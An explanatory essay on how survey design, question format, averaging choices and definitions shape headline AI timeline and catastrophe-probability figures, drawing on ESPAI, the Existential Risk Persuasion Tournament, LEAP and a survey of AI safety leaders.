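# How fragile are headline statistics about AI timelines and catastrophe probabilities

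## What are the headline figures, and what would make one fragile?

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence address when machines will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, or how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe. No current measurement settles either question, so researchers rely on judgement. They survey the scientists who build AI systems, convene panels of people with good forecasting records, or build models that extend past trends. The results circulate widely, usually as a single year or probability, known as the headline figure.

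AI researchers in one survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a forecasting tournament, forecasters with outstanding records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%.

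Personal estimates circulate alongside these, under the shorthand p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, including 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such numbers a gut feeling. Survey figures seem less fragile because they combine many people's answers using a published method. Anyone with the data can also change one step of that method and see whether the figure changes.

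### Four sources

The 2047 and 2116 dates and the 5% figure all come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, 15% of those the team reached. The 5% comes from a question that asked respondents to assume human-level machines will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

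The 0.38% and the 3% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who had top records of accuracy in earlier tournaments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

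The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The panel's best-known date, 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and named 2050 as the even-odds year if that happens (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A forecaster who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

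The fourth source is much smaller. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the AI safety leaders who were due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

### How a question became "2047"

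The most quoted of these figures depends on how Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In their definition, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume no major disruption to science. They asked another group about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two events look nearly identical, yet the forecast for FAOL was 2116.

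Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). Most other questions used 50 years instead of 40, but the team had used 40 by mistake in an earlier edition and kept it for consistency. The two formats produce different dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

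The team also had to decide whom to ask. It wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, up from two in the previous survey, and offered each $50. The HLMI forecast uses answers from 1,714 of those who replied. The team could also reasonably have asked economists or people with proven forecasting records.

The team then removed incomplete answers and those in which the probability of an event having happened fell as time passed, which is impossible. Some respondents wrote "never", but the later calculations need a number. The 2023 analysis used 100,000,000 years for these answers, and the 2022 analysis used the largest number that anyone else had given. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of this stand-in made no difference. Leaving these respondents out, however, would remove the most sceptical answers and make the combined date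 earlier.

At this stage, each respondent's answers give three points on a graph. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which are the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data. To estimate what that person would say about other years, an analyst needs a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Two numbers control the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses the third. The fitted curve therefore differs slightly from the person's answers.

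The team combined 1,714 curves into one by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. It could have used the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. The two can differ greatly. When asked directly how many years it would take for HLMI to become as likely as not, respondents gave a median of 20 and a mean of about 1,310, because a few enormous answers raised the mean. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since no probability exceeds 100%, but the median probability is still a reasonable alternative. Adamczewski prefers it, with very low confidence that it is an improvement.

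The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. This widely quoted year is the median of an averaged distribution, so it need not match the median respondent's answer, or any respondent's. The same curve crosses 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. An editor could have reported just as truthfully that researchers see a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at everything by 2027.

Finally, writers who cite the survey choose which date to report and how to explain it. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* put the earlier year in its headline and explained 2116 as a lag between technical feasibility and social change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report for policymakers (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes the later date as one that requires economic deployment. But the survey question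 included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which rules out both explanations. Adamczewski checked 20 scholarly works that cite the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. In this small sample, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Producing a headline date requires seven choices: the event, question format, respondents, exclusions, curve, averaging rule and point to read off. If each choice had only two defensible options, there would be 2⁷ = 128 specifications, or complete sets of choices, each with its own date. Running all the specifications and reporting every result is called multiverse analysis.

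### Forking paths

Psychologists faced this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices analysts make in collecting, cleaning, analysing and reporting data. They demonstrated the danger with a deliberately absurd experiment. Undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an unrelated instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger than the other group. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if the song made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 4 of every 100 such studies. Journals conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding.

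A song can't change a listener's age. The researchers got their result using practices that were common in their field. They left a third song out of the write-up, picked the father's age from a longer list of things they had measured, and checked the data repeatedly as it came in, without deciding beforehand when to stop collecting it.

Gelman and Loken (2013) added that the problem can arise even when an analyst runs only one test, because the analyst might have chosen a different test if the data had looked different. They called this the "garden of forking paths". Honest and competent people can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe the best-known case, in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found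 significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

Analysts rarely need a p-value below 0.05 to publish an AI forecast such as "50% by 2047", so they have less reason to search for a specification that produces one. There is also little reason to suspect ESPAI of this, because its team registered the 2023 survey and analysis in advance and reused the gamma curves, the averaging and most of the questions from the 2016 edition. But registration doesn't show what similar analyses would have found, and somebody still had to choose a number. In some ways a forecast is more sensitive to such choices than an experiment. A small change to an experiment matters most when it moves the p-value across 0.05, whereas shifting a timeline by more than a few months can change the published year.

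A headline figure depends on both how a quantity is estimated and exactly which quantity is estimated. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. Replacing the gamma curve with another curve doesn't change the estimand. Replacing "human extinction" with "extinction or permanent disempowerment" does, and so does using the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If a figure moves when the estimand changes, the analysis may still be sound, because the two numbers measure different things. The harm comes when both are given the same name. Axios points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

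### Error, disagreement, uncertainty and fragility

The band around a forecast usually measures only one of four things that are easily confused, but readers often treat it as a general measure of how far to trust the forecast.

Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some of the people it could have. Grace and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, which redraws respondents at random from the sample many times and records how much the averaged curve shifts. With 1,714 respondents, it shifts little. The XPT groups were far smaller and their intervals are wider, running from 0.10% to 0.75% around the superforecasters' 0.38% and from 0.49% to 10% around the AI experts' 3%. More respondents would narrow these intervals without reducing disagreement among forecasters. Grace and colleagues note that the band in their own chart is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample grew,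 although the forecasts did not converge.

ESPAI respondents disagree widely with one another. When Adamczewski pooled the answers to the task and occupation questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Each person is also unsure. The respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50 has a range of 45 years between those two points. An averaged curve blends this personal uncertainty with disagreement between respondents, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the curve. Suppose two experts each give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving only after 2100, while in a second pair one expert is certain it will arrive by 2030 and the other is certain it will arrive only after 2100. Both pairs produce an average of 50% from 2030 until the end of the century,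 even though the first two experts agree completely and at least one of the second two must be wrong. The individual forecasts make it easy to separate uncertainty from disagreement, because the variance of the pooled forecast equals the average of the individual variances (uncertainty) plus the variance of the individual means (disagreement). Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to the forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them.

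A figure is fragile if it changes materially when one defensible choice replaces another, and none of these three quantities measures that. The bootstrap cannot detect fragility because each redraw keeps the same definition, formats, gamma curves and averaging rule. Surveying ten times as many respondents would leave the figure just as fragile. Disagreement among respondents does not imply fragility either. A divided panel can have a median that barely moves under any reasonable analysis, and a panel in close agreement may give quite different answers to a reworded question.

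A figure that survives every such test may still be wrong, because a mistaken belief shared by respondents will affect the result under every specification. Whether a change is material depends on the decision the figure informs. For a ministry drawing up a ten-year plan, a shift in the forecast from 2110 to 2120 matters little, but a shift from 2040 to 2030 puts the event within the plan's period.

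## How does the format of a timeline question change the answer?

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats differ little in the questionnaire for the 2022 edition of ESPAI (AI Impacts, 2022), because respondents give points on the same curve in both. A person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of existing in 20 years can write "50" beside 20 years in the first format or "20" beside 50% in the second.

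In the 2023 edition, the team randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two formats for all the timeline questions. Random assignment makes the two groups' opinions alike on average, and roughly 850 people in each group answered the HLMI question, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap. Yet answers in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, by 2057, while answers in the fixed-probabilities format gave the same chance within 17 years, by 2040. If the team had used only one format, the headline figure would be one of those years instead of 2047.

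### Results from four surveys

The gap also appeared in 2022, when *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a wait of 29 years in one format and 46 in the other. Although the expected date depends heavily on the format, the wait shortened by 12 years between the two editions in both formats (from 46 to 34 and from 29 to 17). Either format therefore shows that AI researchers came to expect HLMI sooner.

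The effect first appeared in the 2016 edition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a regression to estimate how each respondent's 50% date varied with question format, region, seniority and other characteristics. The fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.34 on the natural logarithm of years, which means timelines were about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), and its standard error is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 49%.

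In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found an effect in the same direction in a separate survey of 296 researchers, begun in 2019. Their less demanding definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They report that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter, but the correct figure is 43%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 61%. Their regression coefficient is −0.570, again on a logarithmic scale, so the wait shrank to e^−0.570, or 57%, of its former length.

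Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone who cites this result to mention that it would not remain statistically significant after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a model tests many variables at once, as theirs did with more than a dozen. The warning is fair, but it gives less reason to doubt the effect of question format than the effects of the other variables, because the 2016 survey had already provided a specific reason to expect the format effect.

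Format may even determine whether a change of opinion shows up. The same team asked 49 people who had answered the original HLMI question in 2016 to answer it again, each in the same format as before. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant for people given the fixed-years format (p = 0.03) but not for those given the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.86). This is only weak evidence that format matters, because the 49 people were split between two groups.

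### Why the formats disagree

Nobody has established the cause, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research, but the published data make some explanations less likely than others.

The question formats give different answers even in the unprocessed medians, which don't depend on curve fitting. Curve fitting could distort the comparison because a respondent who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years has not indicated when the chance will reach 50%, so the analyst must extrapolate with a gamma curve. The medians can be compared directly. If the median respondent expects HLMI to reach a 50% chance after 40 years, then half the respondents give it at least a 50% chance within 40 years. The median answer in the fixed-years format should therefore also be 50%, but in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) it is 30%.

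The same comparison is possible for four occupations in the 2016 data, wherever both formats give a probability for the same number of years. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio, which is the odds, p/(1 − p), in the fixed-probabilities format divided by the odds in the fixed-years format. The ratio measures a shift from 5% to 10% on the same scale as one from 50% to 90%.

| What machines can do | Years ahead | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Odds ratio |
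|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Surgeon's job | 10 | 10% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% | 9.0 |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% | 2.3 |

Answers cluster on round numbers, so no single row deserves much weight. But the fixed-years answer is lower in every row except one, which is a tie. This gap appears before any curve is fitted, so fitting cannot be its whole cause, though it may enlarge or shrink it.

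AI Impacts (2017) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, also gave later dates in the fixed-years format, so the effect isn't limited to AI researchers. It also notes that the fixed-years curves are slightly flatter. People who avoid extreme probabilities would produce flatter curves because they would put large chances too low and small chances too high. The table fits only the first part of this explanation. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave lower answers at the top of the scale, but they also gave surgeons' work a lower chance of automation within 10 years (5%) than the other group's answers implied (10%).

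Another possibility is that the fixed-probabilities format encourages people to assume the event will happen. Respondents must name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, and those who doubt there is one have to write "never" in a space meant for a number. In the fixed-years format, a sceptic can enter a small percentage. This might explain some of the gap for HLMI, but it hardly explains the gap for retail sales, where the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 91.5% chance within 50 years and so had little doubt about the eventual outcome.

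Respondents may also take the years in a question as a hint about which answers are sensible. For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, the 2016 survey team asked about horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, while Zhang and colleagues asked about 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. Forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier in the 2019 survey. The shorter horizons could have contributed, but the researchers also changed the event from a task being feasible to someone achieving it and making it public, and AI had advanced for three years between the surveys. Giving two random groups different sets of years would isolate the effect.

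### Which format deserves more weight

ESPAI has weighted the two formats equally since its 2016 survey, when Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate. Equal weighting is reasonable without such guidance, but it doesn't remove the bias. The combined estimate of 2047 is ten years too early if the fixed-years answers better reflect what researchers believe, and seven years too late if the fixed-probabilities answers do.

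Some evidence from decision analysis favours the fixed-years format. *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables* (Hora, Hora and Dodd, 1992) compared similar methods using scientists and engineers. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) later found that participants did slightly but consistently better when they judged the probability of fixed values than when they judged the values for fixed probabilities. When judging fixed values, they gave more accurate and less often contradictory estimates and worked slightly faster, and most of them preferred this method.

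If that advantage carried over to AI timelines, it would justify moving the headline date somewhat towards 2057. But the advantage was small, and forecasting an unprecedented technology decades ahead may be a different kind of task. Dropping the fixed-probabilities format would also make ESPAI harder to compare with other surveys of HLMI timelines before 2016, which used that format. Comparing ESPAI's combined date with those surveys already mixes a format effect into an apparent change of opinion.

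### The 23% chance of rapid progress

ESPAI's two formats ask for the same quantity, but in the first wave of LEAP the choice of format changed the quantity being estimated. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The report initially presented the 23% as the probability that the average expert gave to the rapid scenario, although it was a prediction of the share of the panel that would choose it.

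Asking forecasters to predict a vote share can produce a different number than asking them for a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, illustrates this with the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. Suppose a forecaster thinks it has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 and must predict what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. The actual share will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard reasons that the forecaster should answer 100%, the more likely of the two.

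The best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is proportional to the error, the forecaster should give the median outcome, 100%. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, large misses count for much more, and the forecaster should give the average outcome, 51%. Under the second rule, the best vote-share forecast equals the probability, provided the forecaster expects the voters to be unanimous and correct.

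Asking forecasters which scenario an expert panel will choose can produce a different answer from asking which scenario will happen. A footnote in the original report on the LEAP survey of AI experts described its question in roughly the first way. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the blogger titotal illustrates the difference with a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. Suppose this panelist thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. The panelist should then give a 36% chance that the panel picks "rapid" (0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361). If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the figure would be 28%.

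Panelists had to predict the vote share, which differs from both of those. titotal imagines a panel of 57 in which 49 members will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will choose it if not. For a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, the average outcome is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 members, or 37% of the panel. The median outcome is 13 members, or 23%, which matches the panelist's belief only by coincidence. (The article gives 35% and 20%, which don't follow from 49 and 13.) LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the panelist's best answer would be 37%.

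The published 23% is consistent with very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist's best answer was 23%. If the panelist again expected 49 members to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 to choose it otherwise, that answer would imply only a 0.3% chance of rapid progress, because 13 members already make up 22.8% of the panel. If the panelist expected those shares to be 90% and 10%, the same answer would imply a 16% chance. If the panelist expected the panel to be unanimous and accurate, it would imply 23%. The question did not cover how well panelists expected one another to judge, so nobody can tell which conversion is right.

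Panelists may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted he had read it as a question about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. If others made similar mistakes, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this format partly so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that predicting the panel's view helps to separate it from personal bias. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will describe progress as rapid whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his peers will say. titotal replied that one number cannot separate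 the two. An answer of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

The institute has since corrected the report and its online announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but much less useful to readers who want to know how likely rapid progress is. Karger pointed out that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that the error does not invalidate the rest of the report. The error affects one of 18 questions, but that question is one of only a handful about AI progress in general. The article proposes asking for the probability directly, then adding questions that the institute can score, such as what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if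 progress really were rapid.

### The missing bottom of the scale

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, with occasional human help. Panelists had no option that described stagnation. Labelling so much progress "slow" might lead them to treat it as the minimum and shift their answers towards faster progress.

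Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that a panelist who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the average expert would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if most of the panel had considered it a high bar. The software part of the scenario has since come to look modest, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

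We can't tell from that progress, or from the answers themselves, whether the scale influenced the answers in 2025. As Bouchard pointed out, if the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could have argued just as easily that the panelists had seen past the labels. To detect a wording effect, researchers have to give different wordings to comparable groups, as the ESPAI team did with its two formats, but the 23% comes from a single wording. Murphy said that LEAP includes other experiments on framing and that the institute would publish more of their results.

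## How far does the definition of advanced AI move the date?

In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, replacing HLMI with full automation of labor (FAOL) moves the combined date by 69 years, from 2047 to 2116. By comparison, the two question formats gave HLMI dates 17 years apart. The two definitions use nearly the same words. HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL requires the same of "all occupations". For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

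If anything, FAOL should come first. An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse doesn't follow, because some tasks belong to no occupation. For any year t, then,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

Respondents reversed this order in all three editions of the survey. The table gives the years in which the averaged curves reach 10% and 50%.

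| Edition | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | Respondents (HLMI / FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714 / 774 |

(In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues put the 2016 date for FAOL at 2136, which hardly matters here.)

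The definition can even determine whether opinion seems to have shifted toward earlier or later dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is just as clear in the unprocessed 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so curve fitting and averaging did not create it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, an odds ratio of 21.

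The evidence for a gap is much stronger than the evidence for the year 2116. The fixed-years questions about FAOL went only 50 years ahead, and the median respondent gave it just a 10% chance by then. So for most people who answered in that format, the year in which FAOL becomes likely comes from the fitted curve. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, discusses the possible causes of the gap and suggests reading "2116" as "maybe never".

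### Rival explanations

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the cause is almost certainly the questionnaire and not who answered it. But the two versions differed in several ways, and random assignment measures only the combined effect of those differences.

One possibility is a pure wording effect. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, then people have no firm date in mind, and the word "occupation" prompts a later one than "task". The answers about a single job fit this idea. AI research is one of the tasks in "every task", so its automation should come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it later. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent expected HLMI to reach a 50% chance after 40 years and the automation of AI research to reach it after 50. The same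 reversal appeared in 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports a median 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, compared with 30% for HLMI by the same year. So whatever makes people give later dates already affects their answers about one occupation, when they don't have to imagine the last job being automated.

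The preceding questions could produce the same pattern. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for that too. AI Impacts concluded after the 2016 survey that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. The survey design doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had answered the job questions first, and it is unknown what they would have said otherwise.

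The median answers to the two questions were close in 2016. Respondents gave 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the occupation they had just named would be automatable, and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. Anchoring on the previous answer would produce numbers like these, but so would careful reasoning, because full automation arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable. However, if every respondent had dated FAOL no earlier than the occupation they named, the median for FAOL could not be lower, as it is for a 50% chance. Unless some people skipped one of the questions, some of them contradicted themselves.

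According to the post, the HLMI group first saw four narrower tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer code. Survey respondents expected surgery and AI research to be automated later than any task on the list. If each group took its examples as typical, automating everything would have sounded much easier to the HLMI group. The best guess in the post is similar, namely that respondents took a "task" to be something narrow and well specified, which leaves out the vaguer responsibilities of a job.

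#### The "no major disruption" clause

Only the HLMI questions began with the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or a collapse could therefore have given FAOL a lower probability without contradicting anyone. The published answers allow a rough test. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that a disruption, with probability d, would prevent it altogether. Then

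P(FAOL by t) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI by t).

The mean answers for 20 years ahead were 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI, so d is about 65%. The average respondent would therefore have to think it more likely than not that a disruption will end the automation of work within two decades. A disruption that only slowed progress would have to be even more likely.

AI researchers are unlikely to have thought this. The questions about single occupations also lacked the clause, yet the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave retail sales a 90% chance of becoming automatable by 2073. Automating retail sales may need less new science than automating surgery, so the comparison is imperfect. The post adds that most respondents probably did not read closely enough for the clause to matter. The missing clause may explain a little of the gap, but probably not most of it.

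#### Feasibility and adoption

Unlike "high-level machine intelligence," "full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy rather than a machine. Some respondents may therefore have estimated when employers would stop hiring people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The team tried to prevent this mistake. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (2016) shows a second reminder to consider feasibility in the question about the last occupation to become automatable, immediately before the FAOL question. The gap that year was still more than 70 years. If adoption explains the gap, respondents ignored two reminders and also expected employers to keep hiring people for decades after machines could do everything better and for less money. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, but the instruction about intrinsic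 human advantages should have excluded those.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues said that, from their experience of testing the questions, it seemed possible that respondents had interpreted the FAOL question as being about adoption. They left this explanation out of the shorter list in the 2025 journal version. The survey data can't confirm it or rule it out. The best existing evidence might be comments from the 2022 survey, because AI Impacts' published questionnaire included an optional box right after the FAOL question where respondents could explain how they had interpreted it.

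The preprint also raised the possibility that people include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. This fits the survey answers badly. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the largest category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Someone who put FAOL in the next century because they expected robots to struggle with physical work would more naturally have named a manual trade such as plumbing. Difficulty with physical work also wouldn't explain the late date for AI researchers, who do most of their work at a computer.

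#### How to separate them

The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the preceding questions, the narrow reading of "task" and the confusion with adoption. The published results don't show how much of the gap each one explains. A new survey could start to separate them by randomly giving half the respondents the HLMI wording and half the FAOL wording, asking a random half of each group the job questions first, and showing a random half of each resulting group the clause about disruption. With the 2,488 people who answered one question or the other in 2023, each of the eight groups would have about 311 members, more than the whole FAOL sample of 2022.

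The post proposes two easier checks. Researchers could ask the same people both questions and see whether they give the same date for each. They could also use existing data to check whether respondents who were shown harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The ESPAI team chose each respondent's examples at random and has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could run the second check now.

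### The definitions now in use

Most recent forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than HLMI or FAOL, but forecasters use the term for events that differ in almost every component. The table compares the two ESPAI definitions with those in two surveys from 2026, LEAP's eighth wave and the February survey of AI safety leaders.

| Definition | Physical work | How much work | Cost | Human standard | Who decides |
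|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Included | Every task | Below human cost | "Human workers" | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Included | Every occupation | Below human cost | "Human workers" | Nobody named |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | Excluded | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to 5 times human cost | 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | A majority of LEAP panelists |
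| Safety leaders | Included | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Below human cost | "Human workers" | Nobody named |

The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions that a system must meet, rather than by the share of human work it can do. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one way, because it requires general robotic ability, which lags behind the rest of AI. It also considers the definition too lenient, because it requires neither the ability to pursue a long project nor original scientific insight, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

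A small change in wording can alter what any of these definitions covers. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, but the survey's wording is "better and more cheaply". With "or", a machine that did every task badly for very little money would count.

There is hardly any evidence on how many years each component of the definition adds. Several of the safety leaders commented that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one guessed that the effect was one to three years. If that guess is roughly right for others, physical work accounts for little of the gap between the dates people cite.

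The safety leaders' definition keeps almost all of the FAOL wording, including the reminder about feasibility, but changes "all occupations" to more than 90% of roles. Their median answer was 2033, 83 years earlier than ESPAI's date for FAOL. The safety leaders are a small group who already work on the dangers of advanced AI, and they answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents. Either fact could account for much of the difference, so it may not mean that the last tenth of jobs will take most of a century longer to automate.

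Forecasts can differ widely even when they share a definition. 80,000 Hours lists three groups that used the Metaculus definition of AGI. Superforecasters in the 2022 XPT gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a stronger interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave 25% by 2029, about 19 years earlier than the XPT date. Forecasts on a single site can also change considerably over time. Grace and colleagues note that between 2023 and 2025, the Metaculus median moved from 2039 to 2031.

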